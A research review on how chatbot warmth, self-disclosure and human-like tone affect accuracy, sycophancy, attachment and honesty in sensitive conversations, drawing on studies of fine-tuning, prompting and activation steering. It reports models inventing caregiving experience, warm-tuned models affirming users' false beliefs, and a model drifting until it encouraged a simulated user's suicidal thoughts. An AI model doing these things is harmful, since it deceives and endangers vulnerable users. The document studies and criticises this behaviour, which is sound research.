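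Some replies included claims of personal caregiving experience, such as "I've been in similar situations" and "I've been there too." Most of these came from Meta's Llama. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini generally wrote that "many caregivers share these feelings," and MedGemma, a model for medical uses, mostly reflected the person's feelings back to them ("It sounds like you're feeling really worried"). So a model told to sound like a peer won't necessarily invent personal experience.

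The researchers read and coded 637 of the replies themselves but did not show them to caregivers. They also don't report how many of the replies claimed experience. Their objections are therefore based on the wording and don't show that caregivers felt deceived.

Goel and colleagues argue that "I've been there" works as a credential in a support group. Members use it to decide whose advice to believe and who will understand their guilt or resentment. When a model uses the phrase, it claims authority that people earn by caring for someone. The researchers also object to the subtler "many caregivers have shared with me," which suggests that the model learned about caregiving from people confiding in it.

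The human members' stories also contained information. In one that the researchers paraphrase, a family thought turning off the stove would keep their mother safe, until she found another way to use it. In one reply, Llama wrote "I've been there too" and then suggested making mealtimes more engaging, which it could have done without the claim. Deleting invented experience from such a reply would remove almost no practical content, because the model had no real event to draw on.

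Goel and colleagues would keep the validation and recommend sentences such as "That sounds overwhelming." They suggest a system could find real caregivers' stories, shared with consent and clearly sourced, or direct people to a human support group when they need someone who has lived through the same thing.

### When a chatbot confides in the user

Some designers have chatbots talk about themselves because people tend to share private things with those who do the same, which psychologists call reciprocal self-disclosure. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports that in a 2020 experiment by Yi-Chieh Lee and coauthors, a chatbot's self-disclosure led people to say more about sensitive topics and made the conversation feel more intimate. A drawback, according to the 2026 paper, is that many users wrongly believe health privacy law protects what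 they tell a chatbot.

A chatbot can be more useful when it talks about itself. In *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, Park, Park and Seo describe a chatbot that told students about its own worries before asking about theirs. These students named the sources of their stress more concretely and made more actionable coping plans than students who used an otherwise identical version without these disclosures.

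But a chatbot's stories about itself don't replace support. Meng and Dai (2021), in *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, varied whether a conversation partner offered emotional support and whether it talked about its own experiences. Self-disclosure helped calm people's worries when it came with support, but a chatbot that only talked about itself reduced stress less than one that didn't respond to the person's stress at all.

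People can also benefit from confiding in a chatbot even if they think it has no inner life to share. In 2018, Ho, Hancock and Miner had people talk to a partner whom they believed to be either a chatbot or a person. Participants disclosed as much to the supposed chatbot as to the supposed person and felt similar immediate benefits, according to Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that the study had 98 participants and that the benefits depended on talking about feelings and not just facts. However, the experiment did not vary whether the partner talked about itself.

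### How deep the confession goes

The effect of a chatbot's self-disclosure may depend on how personal it is. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, had 193 Korean students click through a scripted session with an AI counselor. In one version, the counselor presented facts about problems such as academic stress. In another, it presented the same information as a painful experience someone had described to it. In the third, it presented the information as its own experience and expressed its own negative feelings. The counselor appeared either as a faceless machine or as a photograph of a woman.

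The table shows how close people felt to the counselor on a seven-point scale.

| What the counselor disclosed | Machine-like picture | Photograph of a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about itself | 3.25 | 2.90 |
| An experience someone had told it about | 4.21 | 3.35 |
| A painful experience of its own | 3.45 | 4.11 |

People felt closest to the counselor with the machine-like picture when it passed on someone else's story, but to the one with the photograph when it claimed the pain as its own. Trust in the counselor's competence followed a similar but weaker pattern. Jang and colleagues suggest that a claim to suffer conflicts with what people expect of a machine, and that a human face removes the conflict.

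The peak for the machine-like counselor needs confirmation, because it depends on a group of only 31 people. The researchers excluded another 21 from that group after many responses arrived within a short time and differed systematically from the rest of the sample. Every version of the experiment also included a picture, although most people encounter ChatGPT or Claude as text without a face.

An earlier Korean study, *I'm Hurt Too*, assigned 21 young adults to a chatbot with no, low or high self-disclosure and then interviewed them. Jang and colleagues are probably referring to this study when they cite a finding that deep disclosure failed to create intimacy and unsettled some users.

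The most popular and most believable versions were therefore not the most honest. The story that someone "told" the counselor was as fictional as the counselor's own, and it resembles the borrowed authority that Goel and colleagues criticize. With the photograph, people rated the counselor as more authentic when it claimed its own pain than when it disclosed nothing. Jang and colleagues warn that a human appearance may make such claims credible even though they aren't based on any experience.

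A chatbot can also talk about itself to create distance. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared a chatbot that introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" who would forget the conversation with one that called itself a "friendly companion" who would remember it. When the first session was about loneliness, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger. When it was about hobbies, that difference disappeared and people enjoyed the companion more.

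The stranger's introduction was not entirely honest either. It promised to forget, but the researchers logged everyone's messages for debugging and word counts, without reading them. An unemotional statement about a system can still mislead people about something that matters to them.

### Saying "I don't have feelings"

Some developers might want a model to deny having feelings as well as stop claiming them, with a line such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings." There doesn't seem to be an experiment that compares supportive replies with and without this line, although a small or recent one could easily have been missed. Nobody can say with confidence whether the line would reassure a grieving person, hurt them or make no difference.

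The most closely related discussion is about reminders that a chatbot is not human, which some laws now require. In a 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, people who seek out a chatbot already know what it is, and a reminder could increase the distress of someone who is isolated. The paper predicts these effects but does not test them in an experiment with users. Michigan State University (2026) describes it as a call for research on the best wording and on how reminders affect emotional dependence.

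A disclaimer may not change what people perceive. According to a post on the University of Oxford's practical ethics blog, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes may not be enough, and even better-designed warnings may fail to override the tendency to see a mind behind the words. If so, a model's denial that it has feelings could interrupt a painful conversation without changing the user's belief that it does.

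Researchers could test this with a simple experiment. They could take one supportive reply, add "I'm an AI" to some copies and "I don't have feelings" to others, and leave the rest unchanged. They would also need to vary the timing, because denying feelings in answer to "Do you care about me?" is very different from denying them after a user shares news of a death.

### What a model can honestly say about itself

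The case against invented experience is the clearest of the honesty arguments. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* accuses companies of building chatbots that deceptively present themselves as having uniquely human qualities. People say "I've been there too" to report a fact, and a caregiver may follow a chatbot's advice because of it. "I'm sorry to hear that" might be defended as a courtesy, which is how Liu suggested participants in the sympathy experiment treated it.

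A flat denial, such as "I have no inner states of any kind," has a different problem because it presents one side of an open dispute as settled. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a system feels anything, and theories of consciousness give conflicting answers about machines. The model's own statement adds no evidence, since developers can train a model to claim or deny inner states. In *Stop Treating AI Models Like People*, Luccioni and Marcus state that AI models "still aren't even a little bit sentient." They may well be right, and a denial might protect someone who has begun to believe that a chatbot loves them.

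Someone who thinks models should deny having feelings could answer that people deny many things without being certain, and that nobody hedges about whether a toaster feels pain. The disagreement is then about how confident a developer has to be before a model states as fact that it has no feelings, and whether it would be worse for users to believe in feelings that don't exist or to dismiss ones that do.

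Claims about a model's past can be judged without settling whether it is conscious. A language model has never waited for its own biopsy result or moved its father into a care home. The table applies the distinction to sentences that the biopsy patient might read.

| Sentence | What it asserts | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd call the clinic tomorrow." | A recommendation | It makes no claim about an inner life |
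| "I'm an AI." | What the system is | Yes |
| "I haven't been through this myself." | No such past | Yes |
| "I've had nights like this too." | A past | No |
| "I feel sad for you." | A present feeling | Disputed, with no agreed test |
| "I don't have feelings." | The absence of any feeling | Disputed, with no agreed test |

A developer can therefore rule out invented experience without taking a position on machine consciousness. The model doesn't need to volunteer either of the last two sentences. If the patient asks whether the model cares, it can say that it is an AI and isn't sure whether anything it has counts as a feeling. Explaining this unprompted would shift the conversation from the patient's fear to the model.

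Ordinary use of "I" raises much less concern. Vanderlyn and colleagues acknowledge that it can imply sentience that a chatbot doesn't have, but their chatbot introduced itself as a machine, and most participants clearly understood that they were talking to one. They conclude that the pronoun is acceptable as long as the system discloses that it is a machine, but caution that a single introduction may not be enough in mental health applications.

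Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues are more cautious and recommend considering alternatives to "I," because the pronoun increased trust in information about medications. The increase was very small, though, and the alternatives can mislead too. A patient who reads "Calling the clinic is recommended" has to guess who recommends it and could easily mistake it for official medical guidance, whereas "I'd suggest calling the clinic" makes clear that the advice comes from the chatbot.

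## What happens to a model's answers when its warmth is removed?

Training a model to sound colder does not seem to make its answers less accurate, while training it to sound much warmer often does. This supports a flat style only for factual questions, because the experiments measured whether answers were correct, not how a frightened person would take them. Models can also keep some warmth without making more errors, at least when clearly instructed to put accuracy first.

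The studies in earlier sections mostly changed a chatbot's wording and asked people what they thought of it. In persona ablation, researchers instead reduce the model's warmth or character, keep everything else as constant as they can, and test what it writes. They may make the change with an instruction, with further training, or by altering the numbers that the model computes as it produces each word. Many of the relevant experiments add warmth rather than remove it. Their results are harder to apply to this question, because even if adding warmth makes a model worse, removing it won't necessarily make the model better.

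### Warm fine-tuning

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to sound warmer and then tested their factual accuracy. They began with 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, with equal numbers of factual questions, creative requests, requests for advice and so on. They told GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals as a check. They then fine-tuned the five models on the rewrites, continuing their training so that they would pick up the warmer style.

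Each model answered questions in its own words before and after this training. The questions covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers took the medical questions from exams and rephrased them to be about a relative ("My brother, a 15-year-old…"). GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with human grades.

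Warm fine-tuning raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The original models had been wrong between 4 and 35 percent of the time, depending on the test. Medical errors rose the most, by 8.6 points. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a summary with the same title, gives an example of what a warm model might tell someone who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack: "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!" (The paper's abstract puts the increase at 10 to 30 points. That is more than the average for any of the four tests, so it presumably describes particular models and kinds of message.)

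The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors after warm fine-tuning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much depends on the answer | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Happiness, sadness or anger (average) | 8.9 |
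| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points.)

The warm and original models differed most on the kinds of messages that people facing an illness or a crisis are likely to write. The biopsy patient, for example, might write, "I feel so low, and I think a slow result means it's cancer," which combines sadness with a false belief. Overall, the warm models were about 40 percent more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

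The modified models had not become worse at everything. Apart from Llama-8b, they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, and all five refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, where people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship. A model that learns the warmth may also learn the evasions. The rewriting instructions may have made this more likely. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* reprints those instructions, which asked for the tone of the user's "closest and most supportive friend." This fits Chi and colleagues' finding that a model endorsed people's views more often when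 told to answer as a close friend. The errors may therefore come from playing a friend who takes the user's side rather than from sympathy itself.

The instructions also included requests for validation, reassurance, informal language, "we" and conversational asides, but not for claims to have feelings or a past, which critics find most deceptive. The experiment can't show which of the requested elements raised the error rate, and it is weak evidence about the claims it left out.

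### Cold fine-tuning

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, to be colder, using the same conversations but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. Depending on the model and the kind of message, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Llama-70b improved, while the other two changed little. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the comparisons.

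The experiment found that adding warmth made models less accurate, while removing it did not clearly reduce accuracy. It is weaker evidence that removing warmth makes a model more accurate. Suppose an ordinary model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, 27 after warm fine-tuning and 20 after cold fine-tuning. A developer who had added the warmth would gain seven correct answers by undoing it, but one who made the ordinary model colder would gain none.

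Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies also differed in more than tone. A direct reply commits to an answer and hedges less, which could raise its score whether or not it is kind. For GPT-4o, cold training was unstable, so the researchers used a lower learning rate than for warm training, which made each example change the model less. That alone might have kept the cold version closer to the original.

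They also tested warmth without fine-tuning by giving the same three models the warm instructions in a system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. The drops were generally smaller than those from fine-tuning and varied more between models and tests.

None of these tests involved a distressed person reading an answer. "A wait of several days is normal" would earn full marks even if the patient felt dismissed and closed the window. The test questions also stated what the person wanted to know, but the biopsy patient asked no question. A model would first have to work out what might help, and a cold model could be worse at that without scoring lower on these tests.

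### Training on the replies as they were

Warmth may have caused little of the damage. Training a model on old ChatGPT conversations could make it less accurate whatever their tone, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not train any model on ChatGPT's original replies. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* reports an experiment that included such models. The researchers took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on them. One version of each model was trained on the original replies and another on warm rewrites.

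The table shows how much each version's scores changed, averaged over the three models.

| Test | Trained on the original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Common falsehoods | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Medical exam questions | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |
| Medical reasoning | −7.7 points | −8.7 points |
| Empathy of counseling replies (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.50 | +0.60 |

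Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the training conversations, which had many turns, and the tests, which were mostly single questions.

The cold models seem to contradict this, since they were trained on the same kind of conversation and didn't lose accuracy. But their direct style could have hidden a loss. If training on the conversations lowered a model's accuracy by seven points and directness raised it by seven, the cold model would look unchanged. Settling this would require training the same models on original, warm and cold replies, and neither team tested all three.

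The newer experiment might also have missed the kind of error Ibrahim and colleagues found. Its questions about medical exams and common falsehoods were multiple-choice, so a model could not soften or hedge its answer. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did well on multiple-choice questions, and their errors appeared when they wrote freely. The newer experiment also used only small models and trained them on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, which gave the training more chance to do general damage.

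A further experiment in the same paper suggests that warmth does have some downside. The researchers trained the three models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests, with every reply in a warm tone. Afterwards, the models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true when asked to write disinformation.

Another version of each model learned to vary its tone by task: direct for logic and arithmetic, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. These versions scored 15, 29 and 7 points higher than the uniformly warm ones on the disinformation test. Their counseling replies were about as empathetic, with scores within 0.13 points of each other on the five-point scale. Neither version was consistently better on medical questions.

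The 7.43-point increase therefore probably overstates the effect of warmth alone on accuracy, though it is hard to attribute all of the increase to the training data.

### Flat by instruction

A developer who wants a flat style can tell the model to use one. The same researchers gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama-8b a series of increasingly warm instructions. The flattest was to be direct and concise, with no "emotional language, pleasantries, or supportive commentary." The warmest was to make emotional connection the highest priority. Another was to put accuracy first and be warm "where appropriate," as long as warmth never led the model to agree with a wrong claim.

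| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini: empathy (1 to 5) | GPT-4o-mini: medical exam | GPT-4o-mini: medical reasoning | Llama-8b: empathy (1 to 5) | Llama-8b: medical exam | Llama-8b: medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3.67 | 75.6% | 60.9% | 3.47 | 55.0% | 43.4% |
| Friendly | 3.91 | 76.2% | 61.1% | 3.75 | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Warm and caring | 4.18 | 75.2% | 63.6% | 4.04 | 53.0% | 39.6% |
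| Deeply compassionate | 4.73 | 74.4% | 62.1% | 4.69 | 51.6% | 33.7% |
| Accuracy first, then warmth | 3.79 | 76.6% | 61.4% | 3.78 | 58.6% | 46.7% |

Neither model lost medical accuracy when the instruction changed from flat to friendly. Even the most compassionate instruction changed GPT-4o-mini's scores by amounts small enough to be chance. Llama-8b lost almost ten points on medical reasoning under that instruction, so heavy warmth may be riskier in weaker models. The accuracy-first instruction scored higher than the flat one in every column, although some of those differences are tiny. A developer who chose the flat instruction for accuracy would have given up some empathy without gaining any accuracy.

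Instructing a model to answer flatly may make its replies less safe. A language model rated 77 percent of GPT-4o-mini's replies to risky requests as safe under the flat instruction, 83 percent under the friendly one and 88 percent under the most compassionate one. The researchers think the warmer instructions drew attention to the user's welfare. Llama-8b showed no clear pattern, so the effect may be specific to GPT-4o-mini.

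Asking for warmth only on emotional topics can also backfire. One instruction told the models to acknowledge feelings in a sentence or two on those topics and to avoid "unnecessary warmth" on factual ones. GPT-4o-mini's counseling replies then scored 3.35 for empathy, lower than under the flat instruction. The researchers suspect that the model applied the warning about unnecessary warmth to counseling too. Llama-8b didn't have this problem.

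Newer models can overcorrect in a similar way. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. In 390 scenarios the risk was sycophancy, and in 110 the user deserved some validation. Instructing the models to prioritize accuracy made all eight less sycophantic but also worse at giving validation that was due. About half of the new failures to validate were severe. In a smaller test, a shorter accuracy instruction increased these failures in three of four models, and an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still increased them in two.

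This is the best evidence from current models that suppression can take away something a person needed, though an accuracy instruction isn't the same as a flat style. In the experiment, 94 percent of the sycophancy failures came after the model's first reply, so tests that ask only one question would miss them.

### Distress and the reward for empathy

A user's distress can make a model less accurate if it hasn't been trained to be warm. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* reports a test that added an emotional sentence to ordinary questions. Llama-8b's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29 percent, and nearly all of the loss came when the sentence followed the question. Sometimes the model offered crisis resources instead of answering the medical question. The versions trained on a uniformly warm tone or on a tone for each subject lost only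 about four points.

Some of these errors are debatable. One of the added sentences was "I feel lost in a dark void, drowning in despair," and a person who ends a medical question that way may need a crisis line more than a diagnosis. A good reply would provide both, but only the medical answer counted toward the score.

The same emotional sentences made the models slightly less sycophantic, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that sadness made warm models more likely to be wrong. But the two tests of sycophancy are quite different. In the newer one, the user stated a view and the models then chose between answers to a question of opinion. They nearly always chose the user's side, with or without emotion, so sadness could hardly make them more sycophantic.

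In a single training run on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding empathy had drawbacks similar to those of warm fine-tuning. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training strengthens those that score well. Another model scored the replies, mainly on empathy. The empathy score of Qwen's counseling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92, and its score on medical exam questions rose by two points. But its scores for factual recall and on the disinformation test each fell by about six points.

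Human judgments may also push models in this direction. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic an AI seems, tested in four studies, and links perceived sycophancy to perceived empathy. One part of sycophancy, labeled excitement, was associated with favorable impressions of the AI, but obsequiousness was not. A developer who selected the replies that people found most empathetic could therefore also select for flattery.

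### "He said," "she said," "it said"

Warmth is only part of what makes a model sound like a person. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, devised a score for human-like tone in general, called HumT, and a way of training models to lower it. The score depends on how likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said" compared with "It said":

HumT = log [ P("He said" or "She said" + text) ÷ P("It said" + text) ]

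P is the probability that GPT-2, an early language model, assigns to the words. "Hello!" gets a positive score because it is more likely to be said by a person than an object, while computer code gets a negative score. The score uses only the first 300 characters, so it mainly reflects how a reply begins. High-scoring texts contain more pronouns, especially "I," and more words that convey warmth.

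Cheng and colleagues change the opening phrases to produce other scores, including one for warmth, which compares phrases such as "My friend said" with phrases such as "The stranger said." Ibrahim and colleagues used this score to check that their fine-tuning had worked, and human raters confirmed that the replies seemed warmer. However, the score appears to be a poor measure of empathy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* compared several measures on pairs of replies that people had rated. The warmth score agreed with people about which reply was more empathetic 31 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for GPT-4o.

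Cheng and colleagues calculated HumT for more than 400,000 examples, largely from collections where people chose between two replies to the same message. The preferred replies were slightly less human-like on average. The difference was largest in a collection with many questions about contested values, where scores averaged about 0.04 for preferred replies and 0.08 for rejected ones. Because HumT is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, this means the ratio was about 4 percent higher for rejected replies.

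This doesn't show that people chose replies for their tone. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues print, the two replies come from different models, and the preferred one is often just a better answer. Asked how to make a piece of code run asynchronously, one model began, "No problem, I can help you with that!" and the other went straight to the methods, which may be what people wanted.

The exception was greetings, where people leaned toward the more human-like reply, though not by a statistically significant amount. In one of the collections, replies about life advice, the topic closest to a sensitive conversation, were more human-like than those about technology, but people still preferred the less human-like reply. Asking for life advice isn't the same as writing after a death or during a health scare, and the researchers don't report separate results for those situations. They caution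 that the collections cover general use and that people seem to favor more empathetic language when they want emotional support.

To lower the HumT score, Cheng and colleagues used a method called DumT. They trained Llama-3-8B to favor less human-like replies, using 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-like one. For comparison, they trained another copy on 500 pairs picked at random. This copy also sounded less human-like than the original, probably because people tended to prefer less human-like replies, but the DumT model sounded the least human-like of the three.

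On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the better of two prepared answers, the modified model did better overall than the original and about as well as the comparison model. It improved on reasoning, safety and difficult conversations, but got worse on ordinary chat, where the benchmark's preferred answers tend to be more human-like. The reasoning gain may be partly due to how the benchmark was built. In one set of math problems, "I" appears in 94 percent of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model that has learned to avoid "I" could score higher without reasoning any better.

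For everyday questions, a less human-like tone seems to do little harm. Annotators compared replies to 500 prompts and preferred those from the less human-like model, DumT, for 40 percent of prompts and those from the original model for 36 percent, a difference that could be chance. Those who preferred DumT called its replies clearer and less wordy, and one disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry." Those who preferred the original called it friendly and engaging.

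### Changing a model from the inside

Instructions and training usually change several features of a reply at once. A more targeted method is to find a pattern inside the model that goes with one feature and subtract it. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with three small models in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, using posts from people seeking support. They distinguished three parts of an empathetic reply: emotional reactions, which acknowledge or respond to feelings; interpretations, which show understanding of the person's situation; and explorations, which invite the person to say more.

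A model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers fed each model 100 replies with emotional reactions and 100 without, then subtracted the average activations for the replies without them from the average for the replies with them. The resulting vector points toward replies with emotional reactions, so subtracting it from the activations while the model writes should weaken those reactions, and adding it should strengthen them.

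Subtracting the vector reduced the score for emotional reactions by about a quarter in all three models. The score for interpretations rose in two of them and barely changed in the third. On a scale from 0 to 2, Llama's score for emotional reactions fell from 0.86 to 0.65, while its score for interpretations rose by 0.24. In these models, a weaker response to feelings did not come with fewer signs of understanding, and may even have allowed more of them.

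However, the three parts could not be changed fully independently. Strengthening explorations, for instance, weakened the other two in every model. Automated systems did all the scoring, so it is unknown whether people would find the altered replies more understanding or just colder. Ha and colleagues also left out posts that mentioned suicide or self-harm, which are among the topics where style matters most.

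Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied a model's whole character. They had three models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and recorded the average activations for each. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' usual helpful assistant. The researchers therefore defined a direction from the average of the other roles toward the usual assistant, and used it to track the models through long conversations.

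The models stayed close to their assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy. Users' painful disclosures were among the messages that caused the most drift. AI models played the users in these conversations. In one case study, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes a model's activations only when they move too far from the assistant:

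h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the assistant direction and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. If v has length one, h·v is the model's current position. Suppose τ is 5. At position 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. At position 3, the smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds two units of v and raises the position to 5.

Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on four benchmarks, one of which tests emotional intelligence. That reduction was measured on prompts that told the model to play a character likely to go along with harmful requests, not on conversations with people in distress. The evidence for those conversations is a handful of case studies, including the one about suicide, where capping mitigated the harmful replies.

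The assistant direction seems to include a good deal of kindness. When Lu and colleagues pushed models not yet trained as assistants in that direction, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, and as friendly or kind. When they pushed Qwen, a model already trained as an assistant, in the opposite direction, it began to invent a human life, including a birth in São Paulo. Capping, which keeps a model close to its usual character, might therefore discourage false claims of human experience while leaving the model's warmth largely intact, although the researchers did not test this directly.

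## Does the style affect disclosure, attachment or health?

A warmer style makes people more attached to a chatbot and slightly more comfortable sharing personal information with it, though people also tell unemotional chatbots a great deal. There is no sign that a month of using a warmer chatbot makes people healthier or less lonely. These conclusions rest mainly on two four-week trials that randomly assigned people to different styles. Most other trials compare a chatbot with something else, such as a diary or a waiting list, so they can't show the effect of its style.

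Neither of the two main trials recruited people because they were ill, in crisis or grieving, so the results are a better guide to the everyday effects of a flat style than to its effects on someone waiting for a biopsy result.

### Two voices for ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the better known of the two trials. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 981 American adults who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed and got replies in ChatGPT's default style. The others spoke to it and heard either a neutral or an engaging voice. The researchers also assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

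The two ChatGPT voices differed in roughly the way a flat style differs from an affective one. The instructions for the neutral voice were to be formal and efficient, to "keep emotions in check" and to hold the same tone whatever the user's emotional state. Those for the engaging voice were to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating," to express its feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions. The voices also differed in intonation, so the trial varied more than wording.

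A language model that classified the messages found empathy in 47 percent of those from the text version, 43 percent from the engaging voice and 29 percent from the neutral one. Because the text version expressed empathy about as often as the engaging voice, the most informative comparison is between the two voices. The table shows how each voice changed people's final scores compared with text, after adjusting for their starting scores and the time they spent with the chatbot. The last column is the engaging voice's effect minus the neutral voice's.

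| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice | Engaging minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.040 | −0.034 | +0.006 |
| Socializing with people (0 to 5) | +0.012 | +0.030 | +0.018 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.074 | −0.114 | −0.040 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.029 | −0.041 | −0.012 |

The engaging voice did not make people more dependent on the chatbot than the neutral voice did, and loneliness was almost identical with both. However, there was little dependence to reduce. After the first week, people scored an average of only 1.45 out of 5 on a questionnaire that asked whether they agreed, for example, that they could not bear to lose access to the chatbot.

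Fang and colleagues report several of the differences from text as highly significant, but their main analysis seems to count each person five times. It has 4,896 degrees of freedom, and adding the nine estimated quantities gives 4,905 rows of data, exactly five for each of the 981 people. Repeating everyone's data five times makes the standard errors too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. After correcting for this, users of the engaging voice still appear less dependent than text users, but neither voice differs clearly from text in loneliness. All four differences between the two voices are smaller than one standard error. In a separate analysis that follows the scores week by week, neither voice had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes.

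People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and an estimated 4.4 with text. The results in the table compare people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, so they would miss some of any harm the engaging voice did by keeping people talking. Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, and people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more.

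The paper also warns that heavy use of the neutral voice was associated with less socializing and more problematic use than heavy use of text. Those results appear to have the same counting problem, and with larger standard errors they could easily be due to chance. But the neutral voice did have failings that would matter in a crisis. According to the automated classification, it overlooked a user's distress and did not suggest human help in 4.2 percent of messages, compared with 3.3 percent for the engaging voice, and it missed chances to offer encouragement in 12.6 percent, compared with 8.3 percent.

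The results also cover fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row or sent too few messages. People who gave up because the neutral voice bored or upset them would therefore be missing from the results.

People who thought the chatbot shared their emotions ended the month slightly more dependent on it, while those who thought it recognized their bad feelings and showed concern socialized slightly more with other people. This fits the idea that claims of shared feeling encourage dependence and expressions of understanding don't. But the researchers tested many such correlations, so these could be due to chance, and people who were already attached to the chatbot may have come to believe that it shared their emotions.

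### A month with a warmer or colder model

The British trial by Kirk and colleagues tests style more directly, because everyone typed to the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers trained a vector for relationship-seeking behavior and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations. Strengths ranged from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and at 0 the model behaved as usual. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half discussed British politics. About 91 percent of those who began the conversations finished the month, and dropout did not differ between versions.

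People felt better understood by the warm versions and sadder when conversations with them ended, but the warm versions also changed other ratings. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones on 100-point scales.

| Rating | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Reliance on the model for problems and advice | +2.7 |
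| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI seems | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |

The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement after the first conversation but only 4 points higher after the twentieth, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Most experiments on chatbot style measure reactions to a single reply or conversation, so they may overstate how much users would miss the warmth over time.

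Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. People became sadder when each week's conversations ended, and their sadness increased faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about the 23 percent of participants who grew sadder to stop while liking the model less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern, an increase of about four percentage points. When a warm version was combined with emotional topics, the estimate was one more in every 11.

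Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the model, so it may reflect regret at losing it rather than addiction. The researchers also used a one-sided test, meaning they tested only for an increase. With a two-sided test, the effect of the warm style would be right at the usual threshold for significance.

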